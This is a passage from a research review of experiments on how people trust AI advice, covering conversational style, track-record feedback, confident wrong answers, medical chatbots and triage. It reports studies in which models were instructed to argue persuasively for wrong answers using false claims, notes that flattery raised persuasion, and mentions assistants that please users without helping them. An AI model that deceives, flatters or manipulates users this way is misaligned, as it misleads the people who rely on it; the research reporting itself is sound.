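In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested a conversational style on 477 people, who were told that they were helping to try out a new AI health assistant. Each person chose one question from a set of samples and received an answer in a more or less conversational style. Accuracy was constant in that every answer was false. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

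People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) likewise report in *The Decision to Verify* that warmth increased agreement with a chatbot's wrong answers, even though people could check them. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* that competence predicted trust across more than 2,000 interactions, but so did warmth and an apparent understanding of the user's state of mind.

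The reason a conversational style has this effect is less clear. In their journal abstract, Liao and Sundar suggest that it weakens people's usual belief that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment. In an earlier conference abstract, also based on 477 people, they instead attribute the effect to a feeling of being in the presence of someone social. Both explanations could be true, but the style's effect on trust is better established than either of them.

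The experiment also tested ways of encouraging people to check. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the assistant:

- no way to verify the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that participants could click to check the answer
- a button that participants had to click before going on

McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that the icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the answer. When clicking was optional, nearly half did so.

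Comparing people who chose to click with people who did not gives weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment. The researchers assigned the button at random, but participants decided whether to use it, and the more sceptical ones may have been keener to check. Suppose that, whether or not they checked the ginger claim, half of the people with the optional button would rate its credibility 2 out of 10 and the other half would rate it 6. If only the sceptical half clicks, those who clicked will average 2 and the rest 6, even though checking changed nobody's mind.

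Random assignment solves this problem if researchers compare whole groups. In the invented example, the group offered the button and the group with no way to verify would both average 4, correctly showing that the button had no effect. The compulsory button tests checking itself more cleanly, because chance determined who had to click. If that group gave lower ratings than the group with no button, that would be good evidence that checking reduces belief in false claims, but it would not show how many people would check if they had the choice.

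Every answer was false, so a button that made people doubt everything would have looked just as effective. The experiment also cannot show, then, whether people who check become better at telling true answers from false ones.

### A voice and the pronoun "I"

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) isolated two humanlike cues, a voice and the use of "I". In the experiment, 2,165 American adults put 20 set questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking to a simulated language model. Everyone got the same answers, so accuracy was constant. In half of the conditions, a computer-generated voice also read the text aloud. The opening line was either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

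People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. But the voice had no overall effect on how risky they thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer, or on whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere. It also didn't change how trustworthy they rated the whole system. Whether a study finds that a voice increases trust can therefore depend on whether it asks about accuracy or trustworthiness.

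The pronoun had no overall effect on any of these ratings. With "I", people rated the answers about medications as more accurate and less risky, but those about careers as less accurate and more risky. The researchers speculate that "I" may make an answer sound like expert advice on medications but like personal opinion on careers. With five topics and several ratings to compare, some of these differences could be chance. The wording also changed by only one or two words in a repeated opening line, which participants may have stopped reading.

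In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern among 1,530 adults. The voice raised perceived accuracy, and the word "I" had no general effect. Adults aged 18 to 26 gave lower ratings for trust and accuracy than older groups, but the cues affected all generations similarly. The two studies used the same cues and had overlapping teams, so the second is not a fully independent confirmation of the first.

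*Believing Anthropomorphism* also shows how a correlation between humanlike qualities and trust can mislead designers. People who saw the system as more humanlike rated it as much more trustworthy, but adding the voice made it seem more humanlike without changing its trustworthiness rating. The correlation may arise because some people give high ratings to everything, or because a good opinion of the system leads people to see it as more humanlike.

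### Eight styles of advice

Experiments on wording are harder to interpret when the style also changes the information. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge whether 40 factual claims were true. After giving a first answer, participants could request advice and then revise their answer and confidence. The advice came in eight styles, with five claims for each. One style stated the key evidence directly, another set it out as a chain of reasoning, and a third asked probing questions. Others left out crucial facts, added absurd ones or tried to mislead.

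Confidence rose under all eight styles. Accuracy rose significantly under five, and across all the claims it rose from 56% to 72%. Accuracy did not improve under the style that asked probing questions. For a claim that Phil Knight, the co-founder of Nike, had created the shoe company ASICS, the advice in that style asked only how the two companies were connected. A person who does not know the answer learns nothing from the question, yet people were more confident after such advice. Part of this increase may come from thinking about the claim a second time, because the experiment had no condition in which people reconsidered it without advice.

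The accuracy of the advice varied, which makes the comparison between styles much weaker. For a claim that Martin Van Buren was the tenth president of the United States, the direct evidence was that he was the eighth, while the style that withheld facts included only the years of his presidency. Any difference in results between those two versions reflects the missing number as well as the wording. Each claim also appeared in only one style, so some styles may have had easier claims.

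Even the benefit of the deceptive styles may be an artefact of how many claims were false. Advice containing absurdities, such as a description of the noble gases as "generous gases", improved accuracy by 18 percentage points. The absurdities may have made people think harder, or just made them more suspicious of every claim. Because 26 of the 40 claims were false, someone who marked every claim false would have scored 65%, compared with the 56% people scored before advice. General suspicion could therefore raise people's scores without making them better at telling true claims from false ones. Sabouri and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the study as exploratory.

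Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. The style they ranked highest surrounded the evidence with distracting context and produced no significant gain in accuracy. Many liked advice that was short and easy to follow. An assistant trained to please such users might learn to give answers that are pleasant to read but no more useful.

### AI judges of AI explanations

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Quality Without Usefulness* that well-written explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy, but their judges were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, not people. A program forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and language models explained the factors behind each forecast in clear prose. In one experiment, the judges estimated the size of each forecast's error. They were right 42% of the time with all the data and 39% with the prose as well,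 a difference that chance could easily explain.

Across the study's experiments, the increase in confidence came more from the presence of text than from its content. In another task, the judges had to flag forecasts based on unusual inputs, and the explanations seem to have made them worse at it. These results aren't direct evidence about human readers, but they matter to a user who asks a second assistant to check the first one's answer, because a smooth explanation may also raise the second assistant's confidence. It may be safer to give the second assistant only the question and compare the two answers.

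### Planted errors and short encounters

An experiment needs wrong answers to measure overreliance, but a large share of them makes suspicion look more useful than it would be in ordinary life. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, half of the AI's answers were wrong, and people did better without it. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, then based on the figures in the earlier table, those with the unhedged AI would get about 83% of the questions right, compared with 77% for those without any AI.

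The value of hedging also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Putting an impersonal hedge on every answer rather than none would raise people's accuracy by about 2 points if half the answers were wrong, but lower it by about 9 points if 10% were wrong, because people would reject many correct answers. First-person hedges would raise accuracy by about 3 points in the first case and lower it by about 2 in the second. If the AI were wrong 10% of the time and hedged only its wrong answers, either type of hedge would raise accuracy by only a point or so, because there would be few errors to catch and people would still accept many of them. These are rough projections, and people might well treat a more accurate AI differently.

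Most of the encounters were also short. Liao and Sundar's participants asked one question, and Kim and colleagues' participants answered eight questions about other people's medical problems. Someone who uses the same assistant every day might learn how reliable its hedges are, or stop noticing them. Sabouri and colleagues told participants after each claim whether they had judged it correctly, but switched them to another style after five claims, too few to establish how accurate a style's advice was.

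## Experiments that change how often the assistant is right

An assistant that has just given four wrong answers deserves less trust than one that has just given four right ones. Researchers test whether people make this distinction by fixing an assistant's accuracy in advance and observing how often people accept what it says next. In some experiments the researchers tell people which answers were wrong, while in others people see the answers without learning whether they were right.

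### Track records with and without feedback

In their four experiments, Jones and colleagues used the procedure described earlier, in which people answer two-option questions, discuss five of them with an adviser and then answer again. In the first, 123 psychology students talked to GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. Over the first four conversations, the model's answers were all correct, half correct or all wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer and was right for about half of the participants. After each conversation, participants gave their new answer and then learned the correct one.

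The second experiment, with another 128 students, was the same except that nobody learned the correct answers. The table shows how many participants switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Assistant's first four answers | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Two right, two wrong | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

People who got feedback relied less on an assistant with a bad record, but without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no difference to their reliance. The result for the mixed record is less certain because, on this measure, it did not differ significantly from either extreme.

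Even with feedback, 61% is a high rate of switching to an adviser that has been wrong every time. By the rule for updating on a tally, a user with no prior opinion of the assistant would put the chance that its fifth answer was right at 17%. But people already have opinions, and someone whose earlier experience of AI counted as much as ten answers, eight of them right, would still put the chance at 57% (8 ÷ 14). Participants had also been least sure about the fifth question. From their stated confidence, the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

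Students who had seen the assistant fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most of them still took its final answer. Across all three groups, the last conversation raised average confidence from 21 to 76 out of 100, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Accuracy had little chance to rise because the assistant was right only about half the time.

### Talking people out of a right answer

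People might resist wrong advice better when they have a firm view of their own. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers assigned feedback at random, which addressed a weakness of the first two experiments, run at different times with different people. They also gave about half of the participants a one-line hint stating which answer was correct instead of a conversation.

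| Share who gave up their right answer | Conversation | Bare hint |
|---|---|---|
| **With feedback** | | |
| First four answers all right | 67% | 25% |
| First four answers all wrong | 21% | 6% |
| **Without feedback** | | |
| First four answers all right | 38% | 19% |
| First four answers all wrong | 48% | 16% |

The track record again mattered only to people who had feedback. The difference between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance.

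Feedback raised the share of participants who abandoned a right answer when a previously accurate assistant disagreed from 38% to 67%. Switching may still have been reasonable, because participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Feedback also showed them this, because the researchers had deliberately chosen two confident mistakes for the first four conversations. Suppose a participant's confident answers are right 55% of the time, and an adviser who has been right four times out of four has an 83% chance of being right again. If their errors are independent, the adviser is right about 80% of the time when they disagree. A participant who reasoned this way would switch, even though the assistant was wrong in this case.

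An assistant's record influences people even when it gives only hints, which contain no argument and build no rapport. With feedback, people followed an accurate source of hints about four times as often as an inaccurate one. On the main measure, conversation did not significantly increase the record's influence, but it did make the assistant more persuasive overall. After a conversation, 42% of people gave up their right answer, compared with 17% after a hint. When the assistant had been wrong throughout and people had not been told, adding arguments to a false answer raised the share who accepted it from 16% to 48%.

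Jones and colleagues also found that when the AI's opening message contained flattery, its odds of persuading the participant were about two and a half times as high, after allowing for how the participant had opened. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the higher odds. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade. Those who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were more accurate at first but no harder to persuade.

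### Doubts that did not carry forward

People without feedback could tell true claims from false ones to some extent. In the second experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them in one of the first four conversations, the accurate assistant persuaded them 83% of the time and the inaccurate one 53%. A track record can't explain this gap, because a similar one (88% against 54%) appeared in the first conversation. In the third experiment, people without feedback accepted 81% of true answers and 48% of false ones when the assistant disagreed with them early on. With bare hints the gap disappeared (25% for true answers and 32% for false ones), so people seem to have noticed flaws in the arguments for false answers.

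Yet by the fifth conversation, participants who had received four false answers relied on the assistant as much as those who had received four true ones, even though they had rejected some of its claims. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. The ratings only partly fit this explanation. In the second experiment, participants said the inaccurate assistant had been wrong more often than the accurate one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but this did not affect what they did next.

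This evidence comes from exploratory analyses, and the advantage of true claims depended on how sure people had been beforehand. The researchers pooled conversations in which the assistant's past accuracy could not explain the result. At 90% confidence, the assistant was about 17 percentage points more successful with a true answer than a false one. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. People usually consult an assistant about things they are unsure of, where this advantage is smallest.

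GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 together conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, and almost never when defending a true one. One question was about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and reaches full size on day 10. It is half that size on day 9, and models told to argue for day 5 conceded 54% of the time. Excluding all such concessions weakened the overall advantage of true claims to just short of statistical significance, but the link with participants' confidence remained.

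By design, the assistant in every group agreed with participants on two of the first four questions and disagreed on the other two, so participants could not judge its accuracy by counting disagreements. Earlier experiments with human advisers found that people could judge an adviser without feedback, apparently in part by noticing who confidently agreed with them. That method works when a person's own answers are mostly right, so someone who knows a subject well may detect a poor assistant sooner than these students did.

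### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and the researchers did not say which. The 386 participants were American adults recruited online, and everyone got feedback. The adviser had been right in either all or half of the first four conversations.

| Share who switched in the fifth conversation | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
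| First four answers all right | 90% | 51% |
| Two right, two wrong | 55% | 45% |

A good track record helped the AI a great deal but barely helped the human. People may expect a machine to keep performing as it has, but attribute a person's successes to luck. However, the human advisers also argued badly. The researchers had randomly assigned them a side, and when defending a true answer they made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that helium makes a balloon defy gravity, compared with about 5% for the AI. A participant who learns that such an adviser was right has little reason to expect them to be right next time. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as the humans'.

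People trusted the AI highly before it had any record. In the first conversation, it persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, compared with 50% for human advisers. After four right answers, the AI's figure rose only to 90%, an increase that chance could explain. This comparison slightly understates the rise, because more of the early answers were true. In a better-matched group of first conversations, the starting figure was 74%. A mixed record lowered reliance well below either starting figure, so feedback mainly reduced the trust people started with.

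Unlike ordinary assistants, the advisers in these experiments were told to win an argument for a randomly chosen side or contradicted the user on cue. The questions also had only two options, which makes an adviser that is always wrong as useful as one that is always right, because the user can choose the opposite. Few real questions work that way. Three of the four samples were students at one American university, nobody earned money for accuracy, and all five conversations took place in a single session. The adult sample had no group without feedback, so it can't show whether older users would also fail to notice a bad record.

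### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Participants in those experiments had to choose an answer, but outside the laboratory people can also say they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to do so. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Such details seldom appear in online text, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered the questions incorrectly.

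Some participants had no AI. Others could ask an AI for its answer to each question or, in the last experiment, saw that answer automatically. In three of the experiments, the researchers paid half of the participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one and left their pay unchanged for "I don't know". The table counts blank and nonsense replies as "I don't know", as the researchers did, and gives all figures as shares of the six questions.

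| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People almost never answered "I don't know" when AI advice was available. In the unpaid groups combined, accuracy fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it, so the advice replaced answers that people would have got right, as well as filling gaps with wrong guesses. Average confidence, measured only in the second experiment, was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

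Paying people for accuracy helped a little. They asked for the AI's advice on 4.93 of the six questions when they were paid for accuracy, compared with 5.44 when they were not. Reminding them of the payment before every question, as in the third experiment, reduced requests from 5.27 to 4.53. In all three experiments, people with AI were more accurate when paid, but they still answered far too often. Someone who said "I don't know" to all six questions would have lost nothing, while on the third experiment's averages, a paid participant would lose about 3 cents without AI and about 36 cents with it.

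Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI can't have been sensible delegation, because the AI was usually wrong. But the decision to follow it may still have been sensible given what participants knew. They did not know that the researchers had chosen questions the model would fail, and nobody told them when an answer was wrong. They may also have had good experience of other assistants. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same six questions, all three failed the hardest one but often got the others right. Someone used to those models could reasonably have expected useful advice about a film.

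The confidence ratings show the mistake more clearly. A patient who can't say whether grapefruit juice is safe knows to ask someone. After a fluent reply, the same patient may no longer feel the need to ask, even though nothing has confirmed the reply. The experiments cannot show how often this does harm when the assistant is usually right, because many of the people who stop saying "I don't know" will then give a correct answer instead.

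### Right and wrong advice from the same assistant

Most real assistants give both right and wrong advice, and the user has to tell them apart. Shaw and Nave (2026) reproduced this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* with seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. A classic puzzle of this type is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the right one is 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

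In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71.0% when the AI was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles, so both figures include many answers reached without the AI. When they opened it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers. They rejected wrong answers nearly three times as often as right ones, so their judgement was better than chance, but they still followed 79.8% of the wrong ones.

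Access to the AI also raised participants' overall confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, and confidence did not fall detectably among those who happened to get more faulty answers from the AI. These participants had reason to be less confident, but nobody in the experiment learned which answers were wrong.

Whether people gain from such an assistant depends on how often it is right. If they behaved the same way at any level of accuracy, they would score 31.5% plus 39.5 percentage points times the share of advice that was right. They would do better with the AI than alone once it was right more than about 36% of the time. With an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would score 67%, even though they would still accept most of its errors.

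Time pressure lowered people's scores but did not detectably change how much those scores depended on the quality of the advice. In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle, and the rest had no limit. Working alone on one puzzle, 32.6% of those with the limit got it right, compared with 46.9% of those without. Among people who consulted the AI at least twice, those with the limit scored 71.3% on puzzles where it was set to be right and 12.1% where it was set to be wrong, a gap of 59.2 points. Those without the limit scored 80.0% and 20.4%, a gap of 59.6 points.

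In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of the 450 participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been correct. When these people consulted the AI, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% against 87.6%. This is better than general suspicion, which would have made them accept fewer right answers too. Payment and feedback came together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

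People given payment and feedback also did better without AI, solving 64.2% of the puzzles compared with 42.4% in the other group. When the AI was set to be wrong, they solved 45.5%, compared with 30.7%. Wrong advice therefore still lowered their accuracy by about 19 percentage points, compared with about 12 in the other group. Motivation made them better at the puzzles as well as at spotting errors, so they had more correct answers that wrong advice could change.

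### Generalising from one answer to the next

A user who sees an assistant get a question right or wrong has to decide which other questions that result is evidence about. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the way people do this the human generalization function, and measured it in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and moral reasoning.

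For most random pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates, so the team concentrated on pairs more likely to prompt a revision. They then trained a small language model to predict when a person would revise an estimate. Across 10,000 random pairs, its average predicted chance of a revision was 46% if the first answer was wrong and 32% if it was right. Wrong answers had more effect than right ones, as they did for the forecasters in the early work on algorithm aversion. For example, a right answer to an easy question about colour barely affected the predicted expectations for a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer made a revision more likely.

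Such reasoning works for people, whose abilities tend to be correlated, but it can fail for a language model. One model in the study, Llama-2 70B, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked the positions of players in a football match but made a mistake on an almost identical question.

Vafa and colleagues also compared people's predicted expectations of eight models, all now long out of date, with the models' actual answers. When mistakes mattered little, GPT-4 matched expectations best. When the user needed to be 99% sure before relying on an answer, it matched them worst, because people who had seen it succeed expected too much elsewhere. But the scores at that threshold were very close, from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best model. The score there is roughly people's average doubt about answers that turn out wrong. People would have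 been a little over 60% confident in every model's wrong answers, and that overconfidence matters more than the ranking.

Before they see any results, people tend to expect more of an AI than of a person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 online workers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate on each topic as the human partners.

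Participants who got no feedback rated the AI 3.0 points out of 12 above themselves on average, and a human partner only 0.8 above. They also expected the AI's ability to vary less from topic to topic. Feedback corrected most of the error within four to six sets. After that, estimates changed slowly, and even at the end people rated the accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate humans. These participants saw a score for every set, which is much clearer feedback than most users get. They only estimated performance, so Kelly and colleagues did not test whether better estimates led to better use of advice. GPT-5's lead over human advisers in the first conversation suggests that high expectations of AI affect what people do, although GPT-5 also had better arguments.

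### Rejecting an accurate lie detector

People do not defer to AI on every task. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people whether written accounts of accidents, operations and missed deadlines were true. Participants saw each account with a judgment they believed came from an AI lie detector, on a scale from a very confident "lie" to a very confident "truthful". The researchers had made up the judgments, which were right either 54% or 89% of the time. Participants gave their own verdict on the same scale.

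When the AI judged an account to be a lie, people's verdicts were on average 19 points closer to "truthful" than the AI's on the 100-point scale, but when it judged an account truthful, they differed by only 5 points in the other direction. People followed the more accurate detector only slightly more closely. For accusations, their verdicts differed by an average of 17 points from those of the detector that was 89% accurate and 22 points from those of one barely better than a coin toss. In Lee and See's terms, this is poor resolution, since a large difference in accuracy produced only a small difference in trust.

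This caution made people using the accurate detector worse than the detector alone at telling truthful statements from deceptive ones. They scored 0.76 and the detector scored 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. General leniency towards the writers can't explain the gap, because the score depends only on how the verdicts are ordered, and shifting every verdict towards "truthful" by the same amount would leave that order unchanged. People must have overruled the detector more in some cases than in others, and on balance they chose the wrong cases. With the inaccurate detector they scored 0.57, not significantly better than the 0.54 it scored alone.

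Loconte and colleagues also found that people departed further from the AI when it was more confident. Part of this results from how departures are measured, because someone who always stays near the middle of the scale is about 45 points from a very confident judgment and 5 from a hesitant one, even if they ignore both. But the departures grew with confidence only for accusations of lying, so reluctance to call someone a liar probably played a part. The researchers point out that people normally assume others are honest and that a false accusation has negative social consequences. They had also assigned the AI's confidence at random, so its confident judgments were no more accurate than its hesitant ones, though participants couldn't have known this.

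Overconfidence also contributed. People are generally no better than chance at detecting lies, but those who thought they could outperform the AI departed further from its advice. Even participants given the detector that was 89% accurate rated themselves slightly better than it on average. This resembles the earlier finding that some distrust of algorithms comes from people's high opinion of their own judgement.

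### Why the designs give different answers

The studies disagree partly because each gave people different information and different errors to make.

| | How often the AI was right | What people learned about its accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | All, half or none of the first four answers | The correct answer each time, with feedback; otherwise nothing |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Almost never | Nothing |
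| Shaw and Nave | About half the time, at random | Whether their own answer was right, in one group only |
| Loconte and colleagues | 54% or 89% of the time | The overall figure |

The accuracy researchers choose for the assistant limits which mistakes they can observe. Participants answering film questions received almost no correct advice, so they had many chances to overrely on it but few to underrely. With a lie detector that is right 89% of the time, most rejections will be mistakes. Neither result measures how common each error is in ordinary use, where accuracy lies between these extremes and varies with the question.

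The tasks also differ in whether people have their own opinion. Few participants had one about the pet in an animated film, so they had little to weigh against the AI's answer. But nearly everyone has a view on whether a stranger's story sounds honest, and following the AI on that question could mean calling the stranger a liar. A user may therefore rely too much on an assistant for obscure facts and too little on the same assistant for judgments about people.

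The usefulness of feedback also varied between studies. When the assistant was consistently right or consistently wrong, people could use feedback to decide how far to rely on its next answer. Feedback did not help them judge the answer itself, as participants in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues were no more accurate after the last conversation than before it. In the puzzles, each piece of advice was right or wrong by chance, so people could not use past results to predict the next one. Participants who had payment and feedback improved there by examining individual answers more closely, which required being able to solve the puzzle. The grapefruit patient could learn from feedback that the assistant is sometimes wrong about medicines, but would still need a pharmacist to know which reply to believe.

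## Advice in use: health, law, finance and news

Laboratory researchers decide how often an assistant will be right. Researchers who study ordinary use have to measure the assistant's accuracy and find out what people did with its answers. Few studies do both. Tests of accuracy usually involve no users, while surveys and field experiments seldom establish which answers were correct.

### Health: the model alone and the model with a patient

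*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults. In June 2026, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter used them to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

A chatbot can get triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care, wrong in both directions. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, rated 51.6% of clear emergencies as less urgent than they were and 64.8% of cases suitable for home care as more urgent than they were. A patient could not correct for this by always being more cautious than the assistant, because that would prevent some of the underestimates but make the overestimates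 worse.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that much of the 51.6% triage failure rate comes from how the test was run. The protocol made the model answer with one of four letters and did not let it ask the clarifying questions it might ask in a real conversation. The rate was not stable across models, and much of it depended on the output format and on how researchers converted ordinary prose into a four-point scale.

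An exam can also make a chatbot look more useful than it is. In a 2025 preprint, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations, drawn from a set of ten, and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked. They also gave the same cases directly to the models.

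| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group. Participants often left out details that the model needed, and they did not always include a relevant condition in their final answer when the model mentioned one. So 94.9% may accurately describe how these models perform when given a complete case, but it is the wrong figure to use for a patient who doesn't know which symptoms matter. The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or read the reply more carefully. The models also date from 2024, and a newer assistant that asks better questions could close part of the gap. A test that gives the assistant the whole case at the start would not measure that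 improvement.

### Trust in inaccurate medical answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice when a medical answer is poor. The researchers took 150 patient questions and the doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online medical service, and generated a second set of replies with GPT-3. Four physicians rated GPT-3's replies, and the researchers used the ratings to class 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions, with one reply per question, without knowing who had written the replies.

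| | Doctors' replies | Accurate AI replies | Inaccurate AI replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Easy to understand (out of 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthy (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (out of 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People trusted the inaccurate AI replies about as much as the doctors' replies. They were also poor at telling GPT-3's accurate replies from its inaccurate ones. They judged 95% of the accurate replies "valid", but also 87% of the inaccurate ones, so a verdict of "valid" would raise the chance that a reply was accurate only from 56% to 58%. A verdict of "not valid" would lower the chance to 33%, but people seldom gave it.

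Readers found both kinds of AI reply easier to understand than the doctors', although the three sets did not differ significantly in length or on a standard readability formula. The doctors' replies look hastily typed. One, about taping fingers for American football, contains several misspellings and a confusing sentence, while GPT-3's reply to the same question is tidy. Fluency may therefore explain some of the difference in trust, but the experiment did not vary it separately from content.

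The label "inaccurate" is not fully reliable. A reply received it if most of the physicians answered "maybe" or worse when asked whether the reply was accurate, and these physicians knew an AI had written it. When six other physicians rated replies without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's and the doctors'. Some of the "inaccurate" replies that participants trusted may therefore have been no worse than the doctors' replies. Participants were also only imagining themselves as the patient, so saying they would follow the advice had no consequences for them.

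### Chatbot advice before a hospital appointment

In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 visits to a large public hospital in China. For a month, the hospital offered a chatbot to randomly chosen patients before their appointments, and the researchers compared these patients' treatment with that of the same doctors' other patients.

Only 17% of the patients who were offered the chatbot used it. If the offer had no effect on those who didn't use it, dividing the average change among all patients offered it by 0.17 gives the average change among those who did.

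| | Without the chatbot | Change among patients offered it | Estimated change among patients who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Had a diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16 points |

These changes match the slant of the advice. The chatbot added a warning 87.6% of the time when it mentioned an antibiotic and 90.8% of the time when it mentioned traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to AI companies' concern about liability, since a company risks more if its chatbot recommends a harmful drug than if it recommends an unnecessary test.

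A warning that appears almost every time is little help in judging a particular drug. Suppose 30% of the antibiotics mentioned were unsuitable and all of those carried a warning. Because 87.6% of all mentions carried one, a warning would raise the chance that an antibiotic was unsuitable only from 30% to 34% (30 ÷ 87.6). A patient who had used the chatbot for a while might learn to discount its warnings, but one who used it once before an appointment would not know how common they were.

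Random assignment makes this good evidence that the chatbot changed treatment, but it does not show whether treatment got better or worse. The researchers found no sign of worse short-term outcomes and note that doctors often overprescribe antibiotics, but they could not rule out that some patients went without a drug they needed. Doctors still decided what to prescribe, and the effects were concentrated among those who described themselves as open to patients' input.

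*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Researchers offered chatbots to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health App. Some used a chatbot with minimal instructions, and others used one of two versions designed to prepare them for a doctor's visit. Clinicians rated the specialised versions' conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient and about as safe as those with the minimal version. Users of the specialised versions more often felt prepared and wanted to use the tool again, but they answered the survey immediately after the conversation, before any doctor could confirm or contradict what they had read. In the Chinese hospital, surveys suggested that patients offered the chatbot were less satisfied overall and found communication with the doctor less smooth. The two studies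 measured different outcomes. The American one also compared chatbots only with each other, so it cannot show whether people would have felt better prepared without one.

### A track record in breast screening

Much narrower AI has a stronger record in medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, published by Gommers and colleagues in January 2026, reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did not raise more false alarms.

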